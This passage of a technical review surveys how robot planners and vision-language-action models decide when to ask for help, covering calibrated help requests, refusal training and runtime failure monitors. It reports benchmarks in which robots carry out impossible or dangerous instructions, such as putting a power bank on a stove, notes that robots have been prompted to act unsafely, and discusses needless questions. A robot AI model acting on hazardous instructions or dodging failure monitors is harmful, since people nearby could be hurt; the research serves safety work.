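In use, the robot sees only the current step, so it applies the threshold one step at a time. This is equivalent to applying it to the lowest confidence in the whole sequence, because that confidence reaches 1 − q̂ exactly when every confidence in the sequence does. The calibration sequences record what the robot sees after *correct* actions, so a mistake could lead to situations they don't cover, but this can't raise the error rate. As long as each set contains the correct option, the robot takes the correct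 action, alone or with the operator's help, and stays in the kind of situations the calibration sequences cover. The first set that misses the correct option already counts as a failure, whatever happens afterwards.

Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, tested the easier approach of treating every step as its own calibration example, using policies that follow written directions through photographed buildings. Most steps on a route are easy, so most of the pooled scores were close to zero, and so was the threshold. At a tolerated error rate of 30%, two of the three scoring rules they tried kept only the top-ranked action on two of the policies, so a robot using them would never have asked for help. Their own method, like KnowNo, uses the worst step of each route. Unlike KnowNo, it has the robot take the top-ranked action, rather than ask, when no option passes the threshold.

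### Results on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step version on a robot arm that sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes. Each trial used three of 28 toys, and the prompt gave the person's opinion of only ten of the 28. Some of the other preferences could be guessed because the imaginary person liked healthy food, but others couldn't, because the list of dislikes included peaches, which are also healthy. The target was success in 75% of trials.

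In a second experiment, a mobile robot in an office kitchen received one-step instructions, such as "put the Coke in the drawer" when there were two drawers. The target was 85%. The team compared KnowNo with a robot that always took the top option and with Simple Set, a simpler rule that adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a fixed level.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Help rate, steps | Help rate, trials |
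|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% | 0% |

Help roughly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, but the robot interrupted its operator in 92% of trials. It still failed about a quarter of the time, which a 75% success target allows. KnowNo and Simple Set each had only 50 trials, and 37 successes in 50 are compatible with a true success rate of about 60% to 84%, so the close match with the target is partly luck.

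KnowNo asked for help less often than Simple Set, by 14 percentage points of steps in the sorting task and 14 points of trials in the kitchen. Ren and colleagues made this comparison more favorable to Simple Set by first tuning it in simulation until it chose plans as well as KnowNo did. When they instead gave it the same 25% error rate as KnowNo in the sorting task, it asked for help on 87% of steps.

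These help rates come from tasks that the team made ambiguous on purpose, so they don't show how often a robot would ask in a kitchen where people mostly say which drawer they mean.

### The right plan and the finished task

In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan but not the arm's movements, which succeeded about 86% of the time in the kitchen. Multiplying 0.87 by 0.86 gives 0.75, so failed movements account for roughly the whole gap. A user who asked for 85% and counted finished tasks would have been disappointed, even though the method worked as designed.

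The sorting task has hardly any gap because the team made the movements easy. They put clear tape on toys such as the doughnut and the waffle to give the suction gripper a smooth surface, and KnowNo's robot failed to pick and place an object only once in 50 trials. For some of the harder kitchen jobs, including putting a plastic bowl in the microwave, they used scripted movements and assumed the robot had the objects' locations.

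The gap could be much wider if a VLA replaced the scripts, because a VLA may reach for its usual object even when the chosen plan names a different one, as happened in the swapped-noun trials.

### The operator has to be right

The coverage guarantee extends to task success on the assumption that the operator always picks the correct option when it is in the set. Ren and colleagues state this assumption and leave human error to future work. Their sorting experiment used a simulated person.

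If each trial has one step, the robot asks for help in a share r of trials, and the operator answers a share h of the questions wrongly, the plan success rate can fall by as much as h × r. In the kitchen, where r was 67%, an operator who got one question in twenty wrong could lower plan success from 87% to about 84%, just below the target. Longer tasks give more opportunities for error. The sorting robot asked on 58% of steps, which is about 1.7 questions per trial if each of the three toys took one step. With the same error rate, up to 9% of trials would include a wrong answer.

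The operator's job is also harder than it sounds. When the right option is missing from the question, the operator has to notice this and stop the robot, although choosing the closest option would be easier. When several options are acceptable, the proof requires the operator to choose the one in which the model had the most confidence. Ren and colleagues listed the options in order of confidence and asked people to take the highest acceptable one. If the robot lists Coke above Sprite and both are acceptable, the operator has to choose Coke, even if they would prefer Sprite.

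Most later experiments still assume that the robot's questions are always answered correctly. In the navigation tests by Feliren and colleagues, for example, the assistant is a program that knows the correct action. Using a program lets a team run thousands of tests, but it also makes the published success rates for robots with help closer to upper limits than to forecasts of how they would perform with human operators.

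### A scene described in words

KnowNo's language model receives a text list of objects that an object detector produces from the camera image. If the detector misses the blue bowl, the list includes only one bowl, the white one, so the instruction no longer appears ambiguous and the robot takes it without asking. The option "not listed here" helps little in that case, because nothing in the text suggests that anything is missing.

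The sorting experiment had a mild version of this problem. The detector had trouble distinguishing the toy peanut butter from the toy meat patty, which were both dark, so the team changed the scenarios so that the two never appeared together. That was reasonable for testing the planner, but a robot in a real kitchen would have to handle both on the same table, and the guarantee would apply only if its calibration set included such scenes.

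### Situations unlike the calibration set

The rank argument fails if new scenarios come from a different source than the calibration scenarios. For example, a family that calibrated its robot in an orderly kitchen might move house, or a visitor might use words that nobody in the family uses. The threshold stays the same, but the 90% guarantee no longer holds. *INSIGHT* (2025), a study of help requests from VLAs, likewise treats the guarantee as formally valid only when the data for tuning the model, calibration and testing all come from the same distribution.

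Coverage falls by different amounts in practice. Feliren and colleagues randomly divided routes from the same buildings into calibration and test sets 300 times. On average, the share of routes on which the prediction set contained the correct action at every step was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they calibrated on some buildings and tested on others, that share dropped below the target, although the share of individual steps with the correct action in the set still met every target they reported. The figure for whole routes matters more for a robot trying to reach a particular room, because one wrong turn can get it lost.

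*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) found a smaller effect in household tasks. It tested KnowNo with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 scenes containing unfamiliar objects and instructions. The set contained the right option in 80% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4, against a target of 85%. On familiar scenes, the figure was 83% for both models. Differences of a few points on 100 scenes are too small to interpret. Nobody can tell beforehand which kind of change will be harmless, and the robot will not ask for help more often just because its threshold is out of date.

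### Confident mistakes inside a good average

Even with a perfect operator and familiar scenes, a robot can meet its overall target and still be wrong most of the time on one type of instruction. Suppose a household gives its robot 1,000 instructions, and the target is 90%. On 900 routine instructions, the robot has the right option in 99% of cases, which leaves 9 errors. The other 100 instructions involve a drawer, and the robot gets 80 of them wrong. The total is 89 errors, or 91.1% success, so the guarantee holds, although someone who often asks for things to go into the drawer would see most of those requests fail.

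The errors can also take two forms. In one, the robot asks a question that doesn't include the right option, and an alert operator stops it. In the other, only one option remains, it is wrong, and the robot carries it out without asking. The guarantee limits the total of both kinds of error, but not the second kind separately.

Ren and colleagues give a kitchen example in which a robot succeeded without asking what an ambiguous instruction meant. The counter held a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of crisps, and the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer". There were two drawers, so the instruction had four possible readings. The person happened to mean the Coke and the top drawer, which was the only option in KnowNo's set, so the robot acted without asking and was scored as successful. Simple Set kept three options and asked for help, which counted against it in the comparison of help rates.

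Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the language model's bias towards top drawers. In their tests, an unspecified drawer was equally likely to be the top or the middle one, so a planner that always assumed the top drawer would be wrong on about half of those instructions and never ask. Calibration does not remove this bias as long as the total number of errors stays within the limit. The method aims for the smallest sets that meet the target, which discourages questions that the target doesn't require.

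Calibrating separately for each type of instruction would help, but it requires a full set of examples for every type, and someone has to think of the types in advance.

### Working out the reasons first

Liang and colleagues argued that success rates and help rates don't show these problems, and they introduced two measures that do. The over-ask rate is the share of clear instructions on which the robot asks for help. The overstep rate is the share of wrong choices among those the robot makes without asking.

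Introspective planning gives the language model examples of reasoning about ambiguity. To create these examples, the researchers took 400 tasks for which people had marked the valid options and had the model explain why those options were valid. When a new instruction arrives, software finds the three most similar tasks and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then writes out its reasoning about the new instruction before it chooses. The choice can go through conformal prediction, as in KnowNo, or the model can list the valid options directly, without any guarantee.

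The table gives results for 200 household instructions with GPT-4, some of them involving safety. The conformal methods had a target of 85%.

| Method | Right option in the set | Help rate, trials | Over-ask rate | Overstep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

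KnowNo met its target to within half a point, but it asked for help with half of the instructions that needed no question. Despite a help rate of 77.5%, it was wrong more than a third of the time when it acted alone.

Introspective planning with conformal prediction removed most of the needless questions. The overstep rate fell from KnowNo's 35.3% to 21.6% because the robot acted alone, correctly, on many more clear instructions, but the number of silent errors hardly changed. Of the 200 instructions, KnowNo acted without asking on 45 (22.5%), and 35.3% of those is about 16 errors. The new method acted without asking on 74, and 21.6% of those is also about 16.

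Only the direct version reduced silent errors, to two or three in 200. It had the best result on every measure except the help rate, where asking less is not always better, but it is the only version without a statistical guarantee, a trade-off Liang and colleagues acknowledge. A designer has to choose between a method with proven average performance and one that did much better on a test set resembling the examples in its prompt. On the 100 unfamiliar household scenes, the direct version still had the right option in 92% of cases, which is encouraging, though the test was small.

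### Training the planner to ask less

KnowNo leaves the language model as it is and adds a threshold afterwards. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained the model with the threshold in mind. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct action. They added a penalty for questions that the robot could have avoided:

L = L_CE + λ × average of 1(p_y ≥ d) × max(p_rival − d, 0).

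L_CE is the ordinary training loss, p_y is the model's confidence in the correct action, p_rival is its confidence in the strongest wrong one, and d is the threshold 1 − q̂. The factor 1(p_y ≥ d) equals 1 if the correct action is in the set and 0 otherwise. If d = 0.28, p_y = 0.52 and p_rival = 0.31, the penalty is 0.03, and training lowers p_rival towards d. If p_y is 0.20 instead, there is no penalty, and the model first has to learn the right answer. Because the threshold depends on the model, the software periodically recomputes it from the calibration set during training.

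The test was a small grid world described in text, where a robot had to find, carry and place coloured objects. With a coverage target of 95%, the robot asked for help on 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% under ordinary training, and finished 49.8% of missions without any help, compared with 41.2%. In 80 scenarios with a different grid and different objects, the help rate fell from 11.7% to 6.0% of steps. Coverage in those scenarios was 98.1%, above the target even though the calibration examples came from the original grid world.

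Unlike "which bowl?", these questions are about how to carry out an instruction. A mission such as putting the yellow ball next to the red key is usually clear. The robot needed help because its small model, with a billion parameters, was unsure which of six actions, such as turning left or going forward, would get it there. Before training, it needed help at every step. Reducing questions of this kind has no downside.

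The same penalty could do harm when instructions are ambiguous. If a training example marks the white bowl as correct because one person wanted it, the penalty lowers the model's confidence in the blue bowl. Recalibration would keep average coverage at its target, but the model might still learn the kind of bias that sent the soda to the top drawer. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Adding vision and predicted outcomes

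*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. In this system, the options in the multiple-choice question are movements that the policy has proposed.

The policy generates several candidate movements from the current camera image. A world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change, produces the likely images for each movement. A vision-language model describes each predicted result in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole". It then chooses the description that fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction determines which answers to keep, and the robot's next step depends on those answers.

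| Options that survive | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carries it out |
| More than one option | Asks the operator what the instruction means |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks the operator to take over, and uses the recording to improve the policy |

KnowNo could only ask which plan the operator wanted. This system can also detect when the instruction is clear but the policy can't carry it out, in which case asking what the operator meant wouldn't help. The team reports a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios over earlier methods that used an uncalibrated vision-language model to choose among movements.

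Yuan and colleagues also changed the score, which affects the drawer problem. When several options are acceptable, KnowNo calibrates on the one with the highest confidence, so its set needs to contain only one of them. The new score uses the acceptable option with the lowest confidence. Suppose both drawers are acceptable, with confidences of 0.70 and 0.20. KnowNo's score is 0.30 (1 − 0.70), and the new score is 0.80 (1 − 0.20). Over many examples, higher scores lower the confidence an option needs to stay in the set, so the second drawer is more likely to stay and the robot is more likely to ask. Yuan and colleagues chose this score to stop the robot from guessing an intention that the person never stated.

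But the system depends on the accuracy of its world model. If the predicted images show the block going into the hole and the real block jams, the robot has based its choice on an outcome that won't happen.

A model that can see the scene may still fail to ask about an ambiguous instruction. *CLARA* (2026) reports that large vision-language models without specific guidance overestimated how well they understood vague commands and often produced results far from what the person wanted. Adding targeted clarification questions brought the results closer to people's intentions. However, the team evaluated visual outcomes and left robots working in real environments to future research.

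A robot can resolve some ambiguity by looking around before it asks. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions*, built a system that responds to "I'm thirsty" by exploring the scene for cups and drinks and working out which of them would be suitable. If the robot finds only one drink, it doesn't need to ask, but if it finds a Coke and a Sprite, exploring further won't reveal which one the person would like.

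## Instructions that cannot or should not be carried out

If a person says "hand me the red cup" and the only cup on the table is blue, no reading of the instruction is right, so asking the person to choose between readings wouldn't help. A robot may be able to follow the instruction "put the phone on the stove", but doing so could start a fire. The microphone may also pick up a sentence from a nearby conversation that wasn't meant for the robot.

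In the cup example, the robot can take the blue cup, freeze, refuse, or ask the operator. A VLA trained only on successful demonstrations will usually take the blue cup or at least reach for it.

### Why the arm moves anyway

A vision-language-action (VLA) model could decline a bad instruction by outputting a chunk of zeros, which leaves the arm where it is. But its training examples pair every instruction with a movement, and some teams also delete the arm's pauses, so the model has no example of holding still.

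*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six trained models hold back when they should not act on an instruction. The models included two versions of GR00T N1.7 and two small VLAs, SmolVLA and Evo-1. The tests used LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one simulated kitchen, and each model started from the same 200 scenes for every instruction it received. A robot counted as not starting only if it completed nothing, touched nothing and kept its gripper within 5 cm of where it began.

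With an empty instruction, all six models started moving in all 200 scenes. Five of them often completed one of the kitchen's tasks. SmolVLA rarely completed any, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of the 200 scenes. All six models also moved when the instruction was "Do something" or "xxx".

The team then gave the two GR00T models instructions that no robot could follow, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither model held still in any of the 400 episodes, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of them. When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, the one GR00T model tested completed a task 63.5% of the time. The same two models followed valid instructions to switch to another task in 92% and 96% of episodes. So in this kitchen, the instruction affected which task the robot did, but an impossible instruction didn't make it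 hold still. The evidence comes from a single simulated layout, and real robots may behave differently.

### Three attempts to keep it still

Jang and colleagues first tried putting "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. This did not stop any of the models, and it reduced SmolVLA's success on ordinary instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.

Their second method, a gate, tests whether the instruction affects the robot's movement. Before the robot starts, the policy produces one action chunk for the real instruction and another for an empty one, using the same image and random noise. The gate computes the average distance d between the two chunks and lets the robot move only if d > τ. To set τ, the team measured how much chunks for one instruction differ when only the noise changes, and took the 95th percentile. For one GR00T model, τ was 1.179. The median distance was well below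 this for "do something" (0.227) and well above it for a genuine task (2.670).

| Model | Ordinary success | Completes some task when the instruction is empty | Ordinary success with the added sentence | Ordinary success with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, the team's version | 92.5% | 63.0% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 96.0% | 73.5% |
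| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 67.5% |
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 80.0% | 87.5% |

The gate worked well on five models, but on π0.5 it blocked 22% of valid instructions and let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes. It would probably not help with the red cup on any model, because "hand me the red cup" can change the robot's movement as much as a valid request does.

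The third method was further training, in which 15% of the examples paired a blank, vague or random instruction with an arm that holds still. Success on ordinary instructions stayed between 91.5% and 95.0% in three training runs. The models never completed a task when the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", though in two of the runs the arm often drifted more than 5 cm. When the instruction named an absent object, however, all three models started moving every time and completed some task in 66–70% of episodes, slightly more than without the extra training. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like an instruction, which doesn't help when a well-formed instruction names an object that isn't there.

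### Failing is not the same as declining

A benchmark that counts only completed tasks records the same failure whether a robot given a bad instruction reaches for a cup and drops it or sensibly stays still. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) is designed to distinguish these cases. It alters LIBERO tasks to create 1,413 instructions that contradict themselves, mention something absent, assume a false spatial relation, or demand something physically impossible. Running each instruction with and without a prompt to check its premises gives 2,826 conflict tasks. The benchmark pairs every run that uses a bad instruction with one in which the same model, starting from the same position, receives the valid original.

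The benchmark compares the robot's movements under the valid and bad instructions, as well as the outcomes. One measure, the target approach ratio, is the distance the gripper closes toward the original target under the bad instruction, divided by the distance it closes under the valid one. If it closes 30 cm under the bad instruction and 38 cm under the valid one, the ratio is 30/38, or 79%. Another measure is the percentage by which the arm's movements shrink under the bad instruction. A robot that stays still when given the bad instruction would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

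These are the results for instructions that mention something absent, the closest match to the red cup:

| Model | Original task completed, valid instruction | Original task completed, bad instruction | Target approach ratio | Reduction in movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 81.8% | 32.0% | 88.1% | 27.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 79.0% | 94.5% | 4.8% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 66.0% | 93.9% | 7.4% |
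| π0-FAST | 77.3% | 45.2% | 90.7% | 10.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 76.8% | 91.6% | 6.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 93.8% | 78.5% | 94.0% | 8.2% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.2% | 76.4% | 94.7% | 10.2% |
| UniVLA | 79.8% | 60.2% | 91.9% | 9.5% |

Most of the models usually carried on with the original task. OpenVLA completed it only 32% of the time, but its gripper still went most of the way to the target, so the low completion rate doesn't show that it was more careful. Hou and colleagues use the term Failed Persistence for cases where a robot's movements still pursue a task that it fails to complete. Across all four kinds of conflict, when a model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the bad one, the average approach ratio with the bad one was still between 59% and 74%, depending on the model.

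Some of that approach may be reasonable, because in certain tasks only the destination is missing and the robot reaches for the object the person named. The benchmark also reports that the first 20 actions closely resemble those of the valid run, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds that the robots kept going. Similarity is exp(−D/10), where D is the average distance in centimetres between the two paths. If the valid path stays on average 3 cm from its starting point during those actions, an arm that never moved would score 0.74. The approach ratio and the small reduction in movement are better evidence.

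Adding a prompt to check the premises helped little here too. The prompt was meant to stop the models from completing the original task under bad instructions, but it reduced their success with valid instructions more. For π0-FAST, completion of the original task under bad instructions fell by 20.8 percentage points, while success with valid instructions fell by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the reductions were 5.4 and 20.2 points.

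### When the robot can do it but shouldn't

A clumsy robot can look safe when given a dangerous instruction because it fails to do the damage. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by pairing safe and dangerous simulated tasks that need nearly the same movement. In one pair, the safe task is to put a power bank on a tray, and the dangerous task is to put it on a stove. The benchmark has 51 risk scenarios in seven categories, including fire, chemicals, privacy and damage to belongings. The main tests used ten pairs and four VLAs, all trained only on the safe versions.

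As the models improved at the harmless tasks during training, they also improved at the dangerous ones. By the end, π0 succeeded in 36% of harmless runs and caused the hazard in 33% of dangerous ones. It reached the "commit" stage, where damage is imminent, in 61% of dangerous runs, so many of the runs that ended safely were near misses.

Chen and colleagues ran 100 trials per instruction on a real robot arm, with a person at the emergency stop and harmless stand-ins for the dangerous items. π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. When told to hand an object to a baby (a soft mannequin), it succeeded 89% of the time with a safe object and 82% with an unsafe one.

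They then mixed in an equal number of examples in which the arm starts towards the task and returns to its resting position before doing harm. On the real arm, unsafe completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while safe completions averaged 47.4%, with almost no average loss. That is a very good result, although success on individual safe tasks changed by between −7 and +18 points. But the refusal examples came from the same scenario templates as the tests, so the results are weak evidence about new kinds of hazard. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that look and sound alike.

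The other remedy leaves the policy unchanged and uses a separate vision-language model to check the instruction and the camera image for hazards. If this model classifies the task as unsafe, the software holds the arm still. In the test, the model flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet. It also flagged a third of the harmless tasks in the fire category. Averaged over categories, it flagged 77% of hazards and 10% of safe tasks.

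Those averages would produce mostly false alarms in a home where danger is rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 instructions are dangerous. The judge would catch about eight of them, miss about two, and also stop 99 of the 990 safe ones. If every stop produced a help request, the operator would handle roughly 12 false alarms for each real hazard.

Researchers have already prompted language-driven robots to act unsafely, so a text channel open to bystanders needs its own limits on what messages can make the robot do.

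### Completing a task safely

A robot that refuses dangerous instructions can still cause harm while following safe ones. It may bring the right cup but knock a glass off the table on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in ordinary simulated tasks by checking the whole movement against eight kinds of limit. These include limits of 200 newtons on contact force, 5 mm on the movement of a bystander object, and 15° on the tilt of a carried object when the task doesn't require tilting it.

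Each of the fifteen policies that succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO runs broke at least one limit in 18–28% of runs. In RoboCasa-365, a set of harder kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke a limit. The most successful policy there, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, succeeded in 81.9% of its runs, but only 44.2% of its runs were both successful and within the limits.

The limits are strict, and exceeding one doesn't mean that anything broke. In one RoboCasa task, every successful run by every policy exceeded a limit, which suggests a problem with the task or the limit as much as with the robots. Still, a robot that only checks whether it achieved its goal would have no basis for reporting any of these runs to an operator.

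Of the failed runs, 58% broke a limit, compared with 22% of the successful ones. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another benchmark from the same year, similarly reports that weaker models fail more dangerously rather than more cautiously. A robot's incompetence is therefore not a safe substitute for the ability to decline an instruction.

Training can reduce the problem. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 on 607 pairs of its own successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, to prefer the safe run in each pair. Averaged over three training runs, the share of runs within the limits rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

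### Teaching a robot to say no

A robot that can produce words can reply to a bad instruction instead of just staying still. According to Hou and colleagues, *Do What? Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Reject the Impossible*, a 2025 paper by Hsieh and others, trained a VLA to detect a false premise and respond with a clarification or correction before acting. Asked for a red cup that isn't there, the robot might say, "There is no red cup, only a blue one." This training requires examples of bad instructions paired with suitable replies.

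Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RationalVLA*, built a set of about 14,000 instructions that a robot cannot or should not carry out. They made some by changing "push the blue block" to "push the orange block" when there was no orange block. They joined a vision-language model to a movement policy and trained the two together. The vision-language model produces either an "act" token, whose internal values guide the movement, or a "reject" token, which the software turns into zeros that stop the movement.

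In one example from the RationalVLA paper, an older vision-language-action model called RoboFlamingo was given an instruction about an orange block that wasn't there. It put the red block in a cabinet instead. It then failed the next instruction, to lift the red block from the table, because the block was no longer there. RationalVLA rejected the first instruction and completed the rest.

The team compared RationalVLA with a simpler setup in which GPT-4o screens each instruction before passing it to a separate policy. The scores below are the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, when the instructions use unfamiliar wording.

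| System | Valid instructions only | With a bad instruction first |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o screening the same policy | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA completed far more tasks than the GPT-4o system, but it already had a large lead without a bad instruction. Adding one reduced the number of tasks completed by 0.22 for RationalVLA and 0.12 for the GPT-4o system. Most of RationalVLA's advantage therefore seems to come from understanding unusual wording, and a separate screening model limited the drop about as well. On familiar, valid instructions, RationalVLA scored 3.53 and the policy alone scored 3.35, so learning to reject instructions did not visibly reduce performance.

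Refusals may be easier to add to a planner than to the VLA below it. Jang and colleagues cite a study by Yeke and others in which planners accepted instructions with false premises but declined more often after a warning in the prompt. However, a robot that can decline may give up too early. *VLN-NF* (2026) tested robots that search buildings for objects that may not be there, and found that simply adding a "not found" action can have this effect.

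In *CollabVLA*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask its operator for help. Before acting, the model writes a short reflection on the situation, and a small classifier uses that text to determine whether the operator should see it. The system adds the operator's reply to the instruction and runs the model again. The training examples include scenes with several plausible targets and sequences in which an action has gone wrong.

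In 200 simulated tasks, CollabVLA asked 1.9 questions per successful episode, while a version of OpenVLA with the same ability to ask asked 7.2. Turning the questions off reduced success at picking up items from 58.5% to 50.8%, and at opening and closing drawers from 63.8% to 55.5%. Tasks took somewhat longer with questions, averaging 36 on the team's time scale of 5 to 95, compared with 32 without. A program again played the operator, here a language model with access to each task's hidden script. Because the tests also covered ambiguity and failed actions, the results don't show whether the model would ask about a cup that isn't there.

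### The red cup, four ways

Taking the blue cup is sometimes the right choice. If someone just wants a drink, they may prefer a blue cup now to a question about colour. Let p be the probability that the person would accept the blue cup, W the cost of bringing the wrong one, and Q the cost of a question. Taking the cup is cheaper on average when

(1 − p) × W < Q.

Suppose the red cup an operator asks for is missing and the robot could bring a different one. If nine people in ten would accept the substitute and a wrong cup wastes 20 seconds, acting without asking wastes two seconds on average, less than the five seconds a question takes. If the red cup holds somebody's medicine, bringing the wrong cup could do great harm, and the robot should ask. But a robot can only make this choice if it has detected that the red cup is missing, and the VLAs in these tests show little sign of doing so.

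| Response | What the person learns | What a benchmark records from the arm's movement |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the blue cup | Nothing until the wrong cup arrives | A completed task |
| Freezes | Nothing, since the robot may be stuck or still computing | No start |
| Refuses | That the robot won't do it, and perhaps why | No start |
| Asks "I only see a blue cup. Shall I bring that?" | What is wrong and what the robot can do instead | No start |

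The tests by Jang, Hou, Chen and their colleagues can separate the first response from the other three and detect when a robot reaches for the blue cup and drops it, but they can't distinguish between freezing, refusing and asking, because they score only movement. Song and colleagues give their robot a way to refuse, but they score only the tasks that follow the bad instruction, so a robot that froze at that step could score as well as one that refused. Sun and colleagues count questions, but only in tasks that have a right answer. To show that a robot handles the red-cup instruction well, a benchmark would also have to score whether the robot's message correctly identifies what is missing and whether the person can use it to get the task finished.

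## Detecting failure while the robot is moving

A robot can understand its instruction, pick up the right pot, and drop it halfway to the stove. A question before the task would not have prevented that. To ask for help in time, the robot needs a runtime monitor, a program that scores the policy's risk of failure during the task and raises an alarm when the score is too high.

Monitors differ mainly in the signal they use. Some use the policy's internal values, while others compare successive action chunks, measure how unfamiliar the situation is, or predict the result of the next movement. A separate vision-language model can also monitor the robot's camera images.

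### From a score to an alarm

At each step t, a monitor receives some of the information available to the policy, such as the camera images, the network's internal values and the latest action chunk. It outputs a number s_t, and the software raises an alarm when s_t exceeds a threshold δ_t. A separate rule determines whether the robot then stops, tries something else or calls its operator.

Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises the false-alarm rate, the share of otherwise successful runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. Researchers often compare monitors using ROC-AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. ROC-AUC doesn't measure whether an alarm comes in time, since an alarm after the failure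 can count as much as one before it.

A monitor that depends on the policy's output usually gets new information only once per chunk. If each chunk has eight actions and the robot carries out 20 actions per second, the monitor produces a new score every 0.4 seconds.

### Using the policy's internal values

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor of the same name that uses a VLA's internal values. Its developers ran π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, and plotted the network's last-layer values in two dimensions. Values from failing runs on different tasks gathered in the same region, which the team named the "failure zone". In one run, the values stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

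SAFE takes these values just before the VLA turns them into actions. Each call to the policy produces many vectors of them, so the software combines them into one vector e_t, for example by averaging. A small network g with two layers turns e_t into a number, and a sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The monitor adds up the results:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

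If the network outputs 0.1 at each of the first 20 steps and 0.8 at each of the next five, the score is 2 after 20 steps and 6 after 25. The score never falls, so lasting trouble keeps raising it. A second version of SAFE uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 that can fall.

Training requires both successful and failed runs, but only one label for each run. For the version that adds up its results, the loss is

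L = Σ_failed Σ_t (t − s_t) + Σ_successful Σ_t s_t,

which pushes the score up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one. Training typically takes less than a minute, and computing a score takes less than a millisecond.

### A threshold that changes with time

A score that keeps adding up will be higher at step 200 than at step 20, even when everything is going well. SAFE therefore uses functional conformal prediction, which applies the method behind KnowNo's threshold to whole curves. The software runs the monitor on held-out successful runs and records how the score changes in each one. At every step, it computes the mean score μ_t and a measure of spread w_t. For each run i, it then finds the point where the score rises furthest above the mean, measured in units of spread:

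r_i = max over t of (s_t − μ_t)/w_t.

The software then picks one of these values, q, by the same ranking rule as KnowNo, with α as the error level. The threshold is

δ_t = μ_t + q·w_t.

With 39 successful runs and α = 0.05, q is the second largest value. If q is 2.4, and successful runs have a mean score of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5 at step 40, the threshold at that step is 1.5 + 2.4 × 0.5 = 2.7. Each run counts as one example, however many steps it has, just as a whole task does in KnowNo.

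The error level of 5% makes this promise about a new run:

P(s_t < δ_t at every step | the run succeeds) ≥ 0.95.

Out of 1,000 runs that would succeed, at most about 50 should trigger a false alarm. This guarantee covers only successful runs, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are correct, because that share depends on how often the robot fails and how many of those failures the monitor detects.

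The guarantee also assumes that new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. SAFE calibrated its detector on familiar tasks and tested it on unfamiliar ones. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three.

### How well SAFE separated failures from successes

The table gives the ROC-AUC for the version of SAFE that adds up its results. "Unfamiliar" tasks are those with no runs in the monitor's training data.

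| Policy and setting | Runs collected | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 500 | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 500 | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 500 | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| A reproduction of π0, SimplerEnv (simulation) | 800 | 89.5% | 84.8% |
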